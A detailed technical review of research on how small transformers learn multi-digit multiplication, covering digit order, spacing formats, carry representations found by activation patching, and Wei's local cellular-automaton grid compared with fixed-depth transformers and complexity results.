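#### Why one layer is enough here

When the answer is reversed, a model can calculate each carry from the previous column's digit product and answer digit. In column 1 of the example, the digit product is 27 and the model has written 0. The incoming carry must have been 3, so the column value was 30 and the next carry is 3. This always works with a one-digit multiplier, because the incoming carry is at most 8 and adding different carries from 0 to 8 to the same digit product always gives different answer digits. The 2024 paper reports that one head in the reversed model attends mainly to earlier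 answer digits, which fits this method.

In the usual order, the model instead has to account for carries from columns it has not yet written. Qiu and colleagues found that its heads cover only three neighboring digits of the long number and argue that this is too few when a carry passes through several columns. In 33334 × 3 = 100,002, for example, the first digit of the answer depends on the final 4. Such cases are rare enough that an exact rule using three neighboring digits would get about 97 percent of random products right, including 47134 × 9. The one-layer model reached at most 91.2 percent in the usual order, so the three-digit limit explains only part of its errors.

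The trick with the previous column doesn't extend to products of two long numbers, where carries can be larger than 9. The 2026 study found that adding layers helped with these products, as did having a one-layer model write out the row products first, which gave 99.6 percent accuracy with reversed answers. It lists 79.1 percent for extra layers alone and 99.9 percent for extra layers with reversal, without mentioning easy examples. Both figures match the 12-layer results from 2024, so the 2026 study's models with extra layers were probably trained on easy examples too.

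### Learning from both ends

The January 2026 study *Shattered Compositionality* trained six-layer models on 100,000 products of a one-digit number and a number with up to 40 digits. The models learned the units digit early, while also learning the other digits from the highest down. If they had acquired the schoolbook steps in order, they would have mastered the units first and the highest digits last.

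Digit order made little difference. The same pattern appeared with the usual order, the reversed order and two artificial orders, one of which put all the digits in odd places before those in even places. It also appeared with 50-digit numbers.

A model can learn the highest digits of the answer long before it can carry correctly all the way from the units, because a carry in such a product rarely depends on digits far away. The next two digits to the right give the correct carry in about 99 percent of columns.

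The error measure may exaggerate the models' early success on the highest digits because it pads short answers with leading zeros. If the test numbers vary in length as the training numbers do, only about a quarter of the answers reach the 31st place, and the rest have an easy zero there. But the study also measured how strongly the models' predictions depended on the operand digits, and this dependence also appeared early near both ends of the answer.

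The five-digit models of Qiu and colleagues, whose numbers all had the same length, showed a similar pattern. They learned the lowest and highest digits first and the four between them later, at about the same pace. This order fits learning simple subtasks before complex ones, since the lowest digit needs no incoming carry and the highest consists only of a carry, but it doesn't fit learning the columns from right to left. A finished model may still use carries, as the head removals suggest, but we can't tell from the order in which it learned the digits whether it follows the school method.

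### Fixed lengths and longer numbers

These results refute the general claim that ordinary training can't teach multiplication. The models of Shen et al., Qiu et al. and Sato et al. became almost perfect at multiplying numbers of five or more digits. Bai et al. showed only that ordinary training failed with their data and format, even with more layers and more time. They did not vary the mix of easy and hard problems. Adding padded products such as 8331 × 0005 to their training set would be a simple way to test whether the two-layer model can learn without its extra target.

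Easy products give the model some help with the intermediate results. The answer to 57257 × 00020 is one of the row products of 57257 × 51422, so the model gets credit for part of the longer calculation. The added target for column values also rewarded partial progress. But easy products are ordinary problems with ordinary answers, and they aren't the only remedy. Satariyan and colleagues got a large improvement by putting spaces between the digits.

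None of these successes shows that a model has learned a procedure for numbers of any length, because the researchers tested multiplication only at lengths that the training data covered. Even within that range, accuracy on products of a four-digit and a five-digit number fell from 100 to 12 percent when Shen and colleagues raised the maximum from 15 to 20 digits and kept the number of problems the same. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, did extend multiplication beyond the original training lengths, but their model wrote out its steps and trained repeatedly on its own filtered solutions to longer problems.

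## A model that succeeds when spaces separate the digits

Small transformers can learn to multiply from answers alone if the answers are reversed and the training data include enough easy problems. In October 2026, Satariyan and colleagues reported that a seemingly simpler change, putting spaces between the digits, also worked. Their model got 89 percent of four-digit products right with the spaces and 1 percent without them.

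The model has six layers with four attention heads each and 4.8 million parameters. The researchers trained it from scratch on a million products of numbers from 0 to 9999, adding leading zeros so that every operand has four digits and every answer has eight. They kept the usual digit order, so the model writes the highest digit first. The two formats for 214 × 365 = 78,110 are:

- **Without spaces:** 0214*0365=00078110
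- **With spaces:** 0 2 1 4 * 0 3 6 5 = 0 0 0 7 8 1 1 0

Each space is a separate token, so the text grows from 18 tokens to 35.

Three runs with spaces, each using a different random seed, reached 89, 80 and 78 percent. The researchers trained the version without spaces only once, but for twice as many steps. That run could have had an unlucky seed, since the seed can determine whether a model learns to multiply, but the gap between it and the runs with spaces is far larger than the differences among those three.

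The researchers also adjusted the mix of training problems so that every possible number of columns receiving a carry, from zero to seven, was well represented. When operands are drawn evenly from 0 to 9999, roughly a third of products have a carry into all seven columns and products with few carries are rare, although the researchers say that products with many carries are rare in random data. The adjustment therefore probably added easy problems, which had made a large difference in the experiments of Shen, Qiu and their colleagues.

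This can't explain the gap between the two formats if both had the same mix, but it may partly explain why the model with spaces learned so well. If the 2,000 test problems also had that mix, the model's accuracy on random four-digit products could be below 89 percent.

### A position with no digit of its own

A transformer predicts each token from the internal state at the position before it. Suppose a model that writes digits without spaces has produced 417, the first three digits of 41779965. The state at the 7 has to represent that digit for later positions to read and also predict the next digit. With spaces, the state at the 7 only has to predict a space, which is trivial. The model then predicts the next digit from the state at the space, which has no digit of its own to represent.

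Satariyan and colleagues call this space the digit's prediction slot. They suggest that spaces help because the slot's only function is to predict one digit.

### The carry as an angle on a ring

The researchers then applied principal component analysis to the internal states in the prediction slots. This method finds the directions in which the states vary most. When plotted along these directions, the states for one column form a ring or part of a ring.

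A second method, a diffusion map, arranges states by their similarity to their neighbors and can follow curved shapes. The researchers applied it to column 3, where the incoming carry varies widely. After the fourth of the model's six layers (block 3, counting from 0), the states lie on a ring, and their angle follows the incoming carry. After the last layer (block 5), this order has disappeared, and states with the same answer digit lie together. The model therefore seems to represent the carry first and convert it into a digit at the end.

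The space has the same input vector in every slot, so whatever the ring encodes must come from other positions through attention. That vector lies at the center of a circle formed by the input vectors of the ten digits. In their own model, Bai and colleagues found the digits' input vectors on a pentagonal prism.

The states cover more of the ring when a problem has more carries. Problems without carries, such as 1021 × 1022, produce short arcs, while those with seven, such as 5176 × 9739, produce nearly closed rings. The researchers explain that problems with more carries also have a greater variety of carry values, which fill more of the ring.

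The arcs don't quite fit this explanation. If no column receives a carry, the incoming carry is always 0, so a code for the carry alone would put all the states for a column in one place. The states probably also contain something else, such as the column sum or the next digit. The researchers also analyzed each group of problems separately, so the arcs and the rings may not lie in the same plane.

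The ring also doesn't prove that the model uses the carry. Large operand digits tend to produce both a large carry into column 3 and a large sum in that column. For random digits, the sums of columns 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.72, so a state that varies with one of these quantities will roughly vary with the other.

### Replacing the carry

Satariyan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses the carry. For each target problem, they chose a source problem with a different carry into the same column and a column sum as close as possible to the target's. The two sums were identical in 90 to 96 percent of cases.

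These two products would make a suitable pair for column 3:

| | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 2564 × 3956 = 10,143,184 | 9423 × 6537 = 61,598,151 |
| Partial products in column 3 | 2×6 + 5×5 + 6×9 + 4×3 | 9×7 + 4×3 + 2×5 + 3×6 |
| Column sum | 103 | 103 |
| Incoming carry | 10 | 5 |
| Column value | 113 | 108 |
| Answer digit | 3 | 8 |

In the target problem, the text before column 3 ends with 1 0 1 4 and a space. After one of the blocks, the researchers replace the state at this space with the state from the same position in the source problem. Every other position keeps the target's state, and the remaining blocks run as usual. If the model gets its carry from the inserted state, it should add the source's carry of 5 to the column sum of 103 and write 8. Otherwise, it should still write 3.

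The researchers tested column 3 with the same carries, 10 in the target and 5 in the source. After blocks 0 and 1, replacing the state at any position produced the expected digit in at most 11 percent of cases. Replacing the state in the prediction slot produced it in 46 percent of cases after block 2, 67 percent after block 3 and 84 percent after block 4. Replacing the states at other positions after these blocks had almost no effect.

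This is good evidence that the model uses the information in the slot. The rise from 46 to 84 percent could mean that the carry is still incomplete after block 2, or that the later blocks fetch the target's carry again and partly undo the replacement.

After block 5, the test only checks that the procedure works. No blocks remain, and the model reads the digit directly from the slot, so copying the source's state must also copy its answer.

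Matching the column sums was essential. In a test on column 4, the researchers replaced the slot's state with the average state from a set of source problems. When the source problems were matched, 85 to 95 percent of the digits changed as expected, compared with about 10 percent, the rate for random digits, when they were unmatched. The researchers replaced the state after every block, including the last, so these figures do not show where the carry is.

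#### Other carries and other columns

A second experiment varied the difference between the two carries. If the target's carry is larger by Δ, the digit should change to

new digit = (old digit − Δ) mod 10.

In the example, Δ is 5 and the digit changes from 3 to 8. For column 3, the digit changed as the formula predicts in 95 to 100 percent of cases for every difference tested. The paper doesn't explain why this is higher than the 84 percent in the first experiment, although the second experiment averaged the results of two models. A difference of 10 can't show whether the model uses the new carry, because the digit should stay the same either way.

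The slots for columns 1, 2 and 7 gave similar results. In columns 1 and 7, replacing the slot's state reached its full effect by block 1. Column 1 is easy because its carry comes from a single partial product. Column 7 has no partial products, so its digit is the incoming carry. In columns 4 to 6, the replacement changed the digit as predicted only some of the time.

#### The carry or the column value?

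Because the column sums match, the expected digit is the same as the source's answer digit, so the test can't show exactly what the slot contains. In the example, the model would write 8 whether the copied state contained the carry, 5, or the column value, 108, as Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge. It would also write 8 if the copied state already contained the finished digit. This last possibility is unlikely after block 3, when the states are still ordered by the carry, but harder to rule out after block 4.

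The researchers propose using pairs whose column sums end in different digits. For example, 8423 × 9537 = 80,330,151 also has a carry of 5 into column 3, but its column sum is 105 before the carry, so its digit is 0. If the model took only the carry from this source, it would add 5 to the target's 103 and write 8, whereas if it took the column value or the finished digit, it would write 0.

### A carry that appears next door

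The carry into column 4 takes a different route. Replacing the state in column 4's own slot had no effect up to block 3. Replacing the state in column 5's slot after block 2 or 3 gave column 4 the expected digit in 36 to 39 percent of cases. The model writes column 5 before column 4, so attention can carry this information to column 4's slot.

The digit in column 5 depends on the same carry. In 2564 × 3956, column 4 has a sum of 73 and receives a carry of 11, which makes 84 and sends a carry of 8 to column 5. The model has to account for that 8 when it chooses the digit in column 5, and the 8 depends on the 11. It can then reuse that work when it reaches column 4. Satariyan and colleagues conclude that in both columns the model assembles the carry in the neighboring slot and then passes it on.

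The evidence for the second half of this route is weaker. After block 4, replacing column 4's own slot gave the expected digit in only 15 percent of cases, not much more often than random digits would. Most of the transfer may happen in block 5, where this test can't detect it. It is also unclear why column 3 behaves differently, since column 4 needs column 3's carry just as column 5 needs column 4's.

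Patching shows where the carry is, but not how the model calculates it. The researchers have not identified the attention heads that move the carry between slots, and they propose studying individual heads next. They also suggest tracking the ring during training to see whether it forms before the model learns the middle columns.

They see no conflict between their result and the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in pretrained models, because those models never trained on a format with a separate position for the carry.

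### Errors of one

Most of the remaining errors are in columns 3 and 4, and nearly all the wrong digits are off by one. By contrast, the errors that Bolton and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-2B preserved parity.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest two reasons a digit may be off by one. The model may get the carry wrong by one, or it may make a small error in the angle that represents the digit, which would turn it into a neighboring digit on the circle. They take both as signs of a problem with the carry, but the second error could occur even if the carry were correct.

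Wen and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation. When they shifted the final internal states of Qwen3-4B toward a higher or lower carry, the answer digit changed accordingly. States near the boundary between two digits, where the model makes most of its errors, needed a shift of only about 0.1 to 0.3, while more stable states needed about 0.5.

The carry potential could help to show whether the multiplication model's errors come from imprecise carries or from the angle of the finished digit. In 2564 × 3956, the potential flowing into column 3 is 10.184, so a slight underestimate would give a carry of 9 and the digit 2 instead of 3. Errors from imprecise carries should therefore be most common when the potential is close to a whole number, while errors in the angle should not depend on the potential.

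### A free position or more room to compute?

Besides separating the digits, the spaces nearly double the number of positions where the model can calculate and store intermediate results. These extra positions could explain the improvement even if it doesn't matter that they contain no digits.

Theory supports the idea that extra positions can help. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that adding meaningless tokens lets certain transformers with a fixed number of layers compute functions that they otherwise can't. The tokens allow more calculations in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. In their experiments, two-layer models learned parity with such tokens and apparently could not learn it without them. The proof is about inputs of growing length, so it doesn't establish what a model needs for four-digit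 products.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) give more direct support in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. They trained GPT-2 Small on ten million products of numbers with up to five digits, padding the operands with zeros to either five or ten digits. The longer padding adds no information, but it improved the model's accuracy, which reached 99 percent for two five-digit numbers. The spaces in their text only made each digit a separate token and added no positions.

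Wu and colleagues also trained models in which errors on later tokens could not change the calculations at earlier positions, so training did not encourage these models to prepare anything for later digits. The longer padding lowered their accuracy on five-digit products from 39 to 5 percent. The ordinary model had therefore probably learned to use the positions of the extra zeros for calculations it needed later.

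*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary text, suggests that both explanations could be partly right. The researchers added a special token after every original token and had the model make its predictions there. Later positions could read a special token only from a short distance away, so the original tokens had to store any information needed for longer. The researchers compared this design with others that had the same extra tokens but did not separate prediction from storage. The table gives the loss on new text (lower is better) for their largest models, which have 1.7 billion parameters.

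| Design | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.458 |
| Extra tokens, which also store the lasting information | 2.410 |
| Extra tokens, with all positions remaining readable | 2.411 |
| Extra tokens, with prediction and storage separated | 2.390 |

The extra tokens account for about 0.048 of the 0.068 improvement, and the separation accounts for the other 0.020. The spaced multiplication format most resembles the third design, because later positions can still read every prediction slot. Column 4 seems to get its carry from column 5's slot, so the model does not use the slots only for prediction.

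Neither extra positions nor empty slots are necessary. Bai and colleagues' two successful models wrote their answers without spaces, though they wrote the digits in reverse order and received extra guidance during training. The spaces may therefore make a good solution easier to find, rather than making multiplication possible.

Satariyan and colleagues mention a third possibility, that spaces help the model line up the columns. This seems less likely, because the leading zeros already give every digit a fixed position in both formats. To find out which explanation is right, they propose three control experiments:

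- **Spaces in only one part.** They would put spaces only in the answer or only in the operands. If empty prediction slots are what matters, spaces in the answer should help much more.
- **Another filler token.** Replacing the space with a different symbol would test whether the effect depends on the space itself.
- **Repeated runs.** Several runs of each format with the same amount of computation would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

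Even the first experiment would leave some doubt, because spaces in the answer also add positions close to where the model needs them. Another useful comparison would put the same number of spaces in a block before the answer and none between the answer digits. The model would then have as many extra positions, but most of the answer digits would not have one beside them.

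## Multiplication on a grid: does the task itself require long-range dependencies?

Putting spaces between the digits only changes the notation, yet it made multiplication much easier for a small transformer to learn. Bai and colleagues concluded that their model got stuck because it never learned the long-range dependencies that multiplication requires. Wei, who proposed a far bigger change than adding spaces in March 2026, argues that multiplication itself doesn't require these dependencies, and that they arise because researchers write the two numbers in a line and ask for the answer after a fixed number of layers.

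### The argument

In the school method, each step uses only a couple of digits and a carry, all close together on the page. But a transformer that reads 8331 × 5015 as a line of text has to gather digits from all over that line to choose a middle digit of the answer. Wei therefore attributes the distance between digits to the notation and the machine together, a pair Wei calls a "computational spacetime". The notation determines which digits are neighbors, while the machine determines how far information can travel in one step and how many steps are available.

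A transformer can attend to any earlier position but has a fixed number of layers. By contrast, in a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, each cell reacts only to its neighbors, but the rule can run as many times as necessary.

Wei calls a property of a task a "mirage" if it disappears with a different combination of notation and machine, and the new combination also has a simpler rule and works better on inputs beyond the training data. Disappearance alone would prove little, because a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, can perform any computation in local steps. Wei accepts this, so the claim about multiplication depends on the simpler rule and the better results.

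### Multiplying 5 by 7 with neighboring cells

Wei uses binary numbers, whose digits (bits) are 0 or 1. From right to left, a 1 is worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so 5 is 101 and 7 is 111. The grid has a row for each bit of the first number and a column for each bit of the second, both starting with the lowest bit. Each of these cells contains the product of its row's bit and its column's bit, and empty rows below leave room for the answer.

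| Row | Column 0 (bit 1) | Column 1 (bit 1) | Column 2 (bit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bit 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (bit 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (bit 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are not the columns of the school method. Here the places of the answer run down the left edge, where a 1 is worth 1 in row 0, 2 in row 1, 4 in row 2 and so on. At every step, each value to the right of the edge moves one cell down and one cell to the left. If xᵢ is the value on the edge in row i, and yᵢ is the value next to it in column 1, then the edge changes as follows:

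new xᵢ = (xᵢ mod 2) + (xᵢ₋₁ divided by 2, rounded down) + yᵢ₋₁

The cell keeps its own remainder, takes the carry from the cell above and adds the value that arrives diagonally. For 5 × 7, the left edge develops like this:

| Row | Worth of a 1 | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
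| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In step 2, the 1 from the top right corner reaches row 2 and makes a 2 there. This 2 becomes a 0 and a carry, which moves down the edge until it reaches an empty row. The result, read from the bottom up, is 100011, or 32 + 2 + 1 = 35. Wei counts six steps for this product, probably including a last one in which nothing changes, so the program stops.

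The rule works because no step changes the total. A 1 in row i and column j is worth 2ⁱ⁺ʲ, and a diagonal move leaves i + j the same. A carry replaces two 1s with a single 1 in the next row, which is worth twice as much as either of them.

The diagonal movement also keeps the carries small. Only one partial product can reach an edge cell at a time, so the value there never exceeds 3 and the carry never exceeds 1, however long the numbers are. In the school method, the carries grow with the length of the numbers.

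### Training a network to apply the rule

Wei could have programmed this rule directly but instead trained a network with 321 parameters to learn it. The network uses a cell and its eight neighbors to calculate how the cell should change. It receives each cell's value v and cos(πv), which is 1 for even values and −1 for odd ones. After every step, the program rounds the results to whole numbers, which prevents small errors from building up.

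Wei trained the network on random pairs of 2- to 6-bit numbers, applying the exact rule a random number of times and then asking the network for the next state. It learned to predict single steps of the rule perfectly in about 4,000 training steps, and the whole training took 15 seconds. All ten runs with different random seeds succeeded. Nine of ten succeeded with 161 parameters, and only three with 81.

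The finished network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, whose products have as many as 2,467 decimal digits. Wei tested 200 random pairs at each length up to 16 bits and 50 at each greater length. Fifty correct answers at a given length are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6 percent at that length.

A better reason to trust the network is that long products contain the same small values as short ones. A cell and its neighbors have only several thousand possible arrangements, so someone could check them all and determine whether the network multiplies correctly at every length.

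Random pairs are also a poor test of long carries. At 4,096 bits, the last partial product takes 4,095 steps to reach the edge, and the network finished after 4,106 steps, so the remaining carries took only about ten. The 4,096-bit counterpart of 5 × 7, (2⁴⁰⁹⁵ + 1) × (2⁴⁰⁹⁶ − 1), sends a carry through 4,096 rows and would take 8,191 steps.

### Five models that fail on the same grid

Wei also trained five other models on the grid. Three were two-layer transformers, one with no information about positions and two that encoded positions in different ways. The fourth was Mamba, a model that reads a sequence step by step instead of using attention, and the fifth was a small network that processes each cell separately. Wei reports that all five learned to predict single steps perfectly, but when they had to repeat the step at lengths beyond those in training, they got no products right.

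The five networks, as Wei describes them, can't all have computed single steps perfectly, as reported. A network that receives only one cell as input has no information about which value will arrive from a neighbor. A transformer that receives the whole grid without position information can't identify which cells are neighbors.

Wei's explanation is plausible for the other three. A transformer's attention is spread over all the cells, so a pattern learned on a small grid can change on a larger one. Mamba reads the grid as a line, which separates vertical neighbors. But the successful network's design rules out both problems by restricting it to neighboring cells. A transformer with the same restriction would have been a fairer comparison.

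### What the grid and the extra steps contribute

Wei's network never has to bring two distant bits together, because the grid already contains every partial product. In Bai and colleagues' successful transformer, the first layer has to find these pairs. Wei's network only has to learn to line up the partial products and add them with carries. It is also trained on the correct next state at every step, which helps far more than training on operands and answers alone.

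A decimal grid would perform even more of the multiplication than a binary one, because it would have to contain products such as 7 × 8 = 56, whereas a product of two bits is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Wei tested only binary numbers and expects decimal ones to need a more elaborate encoding but remain local. The arithmetic supports locality, since with the same rule in base 10, no value on the left edge would exceed 99 and no carry would exceed 9.

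The automaton also gets more time for longer numbers. A two-layer transformer has two rounds of attention per answer digit, whether the operands have four digits or forty, although writing out intermediate steps gives it more computing time, one token at a time. Wei's network gets at least one step per bit, and every step updates the whole grid. For two 4,096-bit numbers, this means about 34 million cells and 138 billion cell updates. The count of 321 parameters leaves out these updates and the preparation of the grid, so it makes the solution look simpler than it is.

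Distant digits still influence the answer. Changing the lowest bit of 5 turns 5 × 7 = 35 (100011 in binary) into 4 × 7 = 28 (011100), which changes all six bits of the product. On the grid, this influence reaches the highest bit through many short moves. Wei compares it to sunlight, which takes eight minutes to reach the Earth and is not action at a distance. The comparison is fair, but it shows that the two papers mean different things by a long-range dependency. Wei means a distance that information has to cover in a single step, while Bai and colleagues mean that an answer digit depends on distant operand digits.

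Multiplication also has costs that no layout can avoid. Brent and Kung (1981), in *The area-time complexity of binary multiplication*, studied computer chips that multiply n-bit numbers. They proved that a chip's area A and computing time T must satisfy

AT > c₁n³ᐟ² and AT² > c₂n²,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the technology. At the second limit, halving the time requires four times the area. The proof is about chips, not neural networks, but it shows that a designer can trade time for space without escaping both costs.

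### Local multiplication without ready-made partial products

A much older result supports Wei's main point better than the grid does. *A One-Dimensional Real-Time Iterative Multiplier* (Atrubin, 1965) describes a line of identical cells that multiplies binary numbers of any length. Each cell has finitely many states and communicates only with its neighbors. The bits of the two operands arrive one pair at a time, lowest first, and the bits of the product come out at the same rate. So local multiplication needs neither a two-dimensional grid nor partial products prepared in advance, as long as the machine has enough time.

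Neural networks can learn to multiply this way too. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, built a network that applies a local rule to a narrow strip of cells, once for every symbol in the input. Its input was the two binary numbers, written one after the other, and it trained only on operands and answers. After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, the best models made no errors in tests of up to 2,000 bits, but only a few of the 729 models in a typical search did this well.

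Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* that success on random numbers can be misleading. In binary addition, a carry runs through k places with probability about 2⁻ᵏ, so random tests almost never include one longer than 20 places. In decimal multiplication, a model with an error rate below 1 percent on random 100-digit numbers could calculate 2 × 2 but failed when 99 zeros preceded each 2. One model failed on 38 of the 100 products of single digits padded this way.

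Notation affected how well these networks learned arithmetic. Price and colleagues found that writing the operands above each other helped small models with addition but made multiplication harder. They got larger models to multiply decimal numbers by training them in base 2, then base 4, then base 10. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) instead wrote each decimal digit as four bits. Two of five models trained this way on five-digit numbers had an error below 1 percent on 50-digit numbers. The same architecture failed with ordinary decimal digits.

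In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small model that moves around a grid, reading and writing one cell at a time. The grid starts with only the operands, written in a line, and the model must write everything else. It trained on complete records of a correct program's moves, so it did not have to discover the method.

Besides random pairs, the researchers tested every pair of numbers that repeat a single digit, such as 777 × 444, because these had proved especially difficult. They found no errors and stopped only when they ran out of memory.

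| Model | Training material | Longest training numbers | Longest numbers tested without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and Sutskever, binary | Operands and answers | 20 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Papazov and colleagues, binary | Every move of a correct program | 5 bits | 600 bits |
| Papazov and colleagues, decimal | Every move of a correct program | 5 digits | 180 digits |
| Wei, binary | Single steps on a grid of partial products | 6 bits | 4,096 bits |

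All of these models work in local steps and take more steps for longer numbers. By contrast, Papazov and colleagues note that transformers trained on arithmetic, even with helpful formats, usually handle numbers only two to three times as long as those in training, and with some errors.

Mamba failed on Wei's grid, but a Mamba model did much better in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), where it was trained with written steps and tool use. Its training covered first operands of up to 20 digits, and it remained accurate up to 1,000 digits, the longest length tested.

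### What a fixed number of layers can represent

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can still represent multiplication in principle. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, proved this for models that answer directly, highest digit first. Their results depend on the model's precision, which is the number of bits it uses for each number in its internal state:

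- **Constant precision.** If the number of bits stays the same however long the operands are, the internal state has to grow faster than n², n¹⁰ or any other fixed power of the length n.
- **Logarithmic precision.** If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length, an internal state whose size grows in proportion to n² is enough.

The first proof uses the fact that multiplication can count. Suppose four people vote yes, no, yes and yes. Write the votes as 01 00 01 01 and multiply by 01 01 01 01:

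1,000,101 × 1,010,101 = 1,010,203,020,201

Split into pairs of digits, the answer is 1 01 02 03 02 02 01, and the middle pair, 03, is the number of yes votes. A model that can multiply can therefore tell whether most votes are yes. Circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, a class called AC⁰, need an enormous number of gates to do this for long lists. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that fixed-depth transformers with constant precision are no more powerful than such circuits.

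Feng and colleagues prove the same limit for adding many numbers, but not for adding two. So the part of multiplication that Wei's grid leaves to the network is not trivial, even with all the partial products supplied.

Circuits that also have majority-vote gates form a larger class called TC⁰, which can multiply, as London and Kanade note. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this class as an upper bound on what a transformer with logarithmic precision can compute without a chain of thought. Some tasks exceed this bound and need written steps, but multiplication is within it. This doesn't prove that a transformer can multiply, because transformers could be weaker than TC⁰, but Feng and colleagues show that one can by constructing it by hand.

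These theorems describe what happens as numbers grow without limit, so they can't explain a failure at four digits. Every number format used in practice also has a fixed number of bits. Feng and colleagues treat the 32-bit format as logarithmic precision because it is large enough for realistic text lengths, and 4- and 8-bit formats as constant precision.

They also trained transformers with three and five layers, using 51.2 million examples per task. Models using the 16-bit format bfloat16 did worse at multiplication than those using 32 bits. In decimal, the gap became marked at three digits for the three-layer models and at four digits for the five-layer models. One possible reason is that bfloat16 has only eight significant bits, so it can't distinguish odd from even whole numbers above 256, and column values in 9999 × 9999 reach 350. But a model could spread a column value over several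 numbers, and low precision may also have made training harder. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether low precision limited what the models could represent or what they managed to learn.

The construction also requires a larger model for each greater length. Wei's 321 parameters work for every length tested because the grid grows instead.

### Where Wei and Bai and colleagues disagree

The two papers agree on more than Wei's talk of a mirage suggests. Both state that when a transformer reads the operands as a line, answer digit cₖ depends on all the partial products aᵢbⱼ with i + j ≤ k. Both also state that transformers have enough capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to training, which they say left the model in a local optimum.

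Bai and colleagues describe the long-range dependency as something multiplication requires, and look for ways to help transformers learn it. Wei disagrees, and would replace both the notation and the transformer so that every step becomes local.

Wei's explanation can't account for why one of Bai and colleagues' models failed and two succeeded, since all three used the same notation and had the same number of layers. Transformers trained by Qiu, Shen, Sato and their colleagues also learned to multiply long numbers written in a line. Wei regards such successes as patches that work only at fixed lengths. That criticism is reasonable if the goal is a method for numbers of any length, but if a model can succeed at a fixed length, a mismatch between task and machine isn't enough to explain why another fails at four digits.

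A weaker version of Wei's claim holds. Multiplication determines which digits affect which, the notation determines how far apart they are, and the computing budget determines how quickly information has to cover that distance. The difficulty that Bai and colleagues observed depends on all three and on training.

Researchers could connect the two papers by training Bai and colleagues' failing two-layer transformer in the ordinary way, but with all sixteen partial products in a line as input instead of the operands. If it then learned the middle digits, the main obstacle would have been finding and multiplying the pairs of digits. If it still failed, the obstacle would more likely be adding the products with carries.
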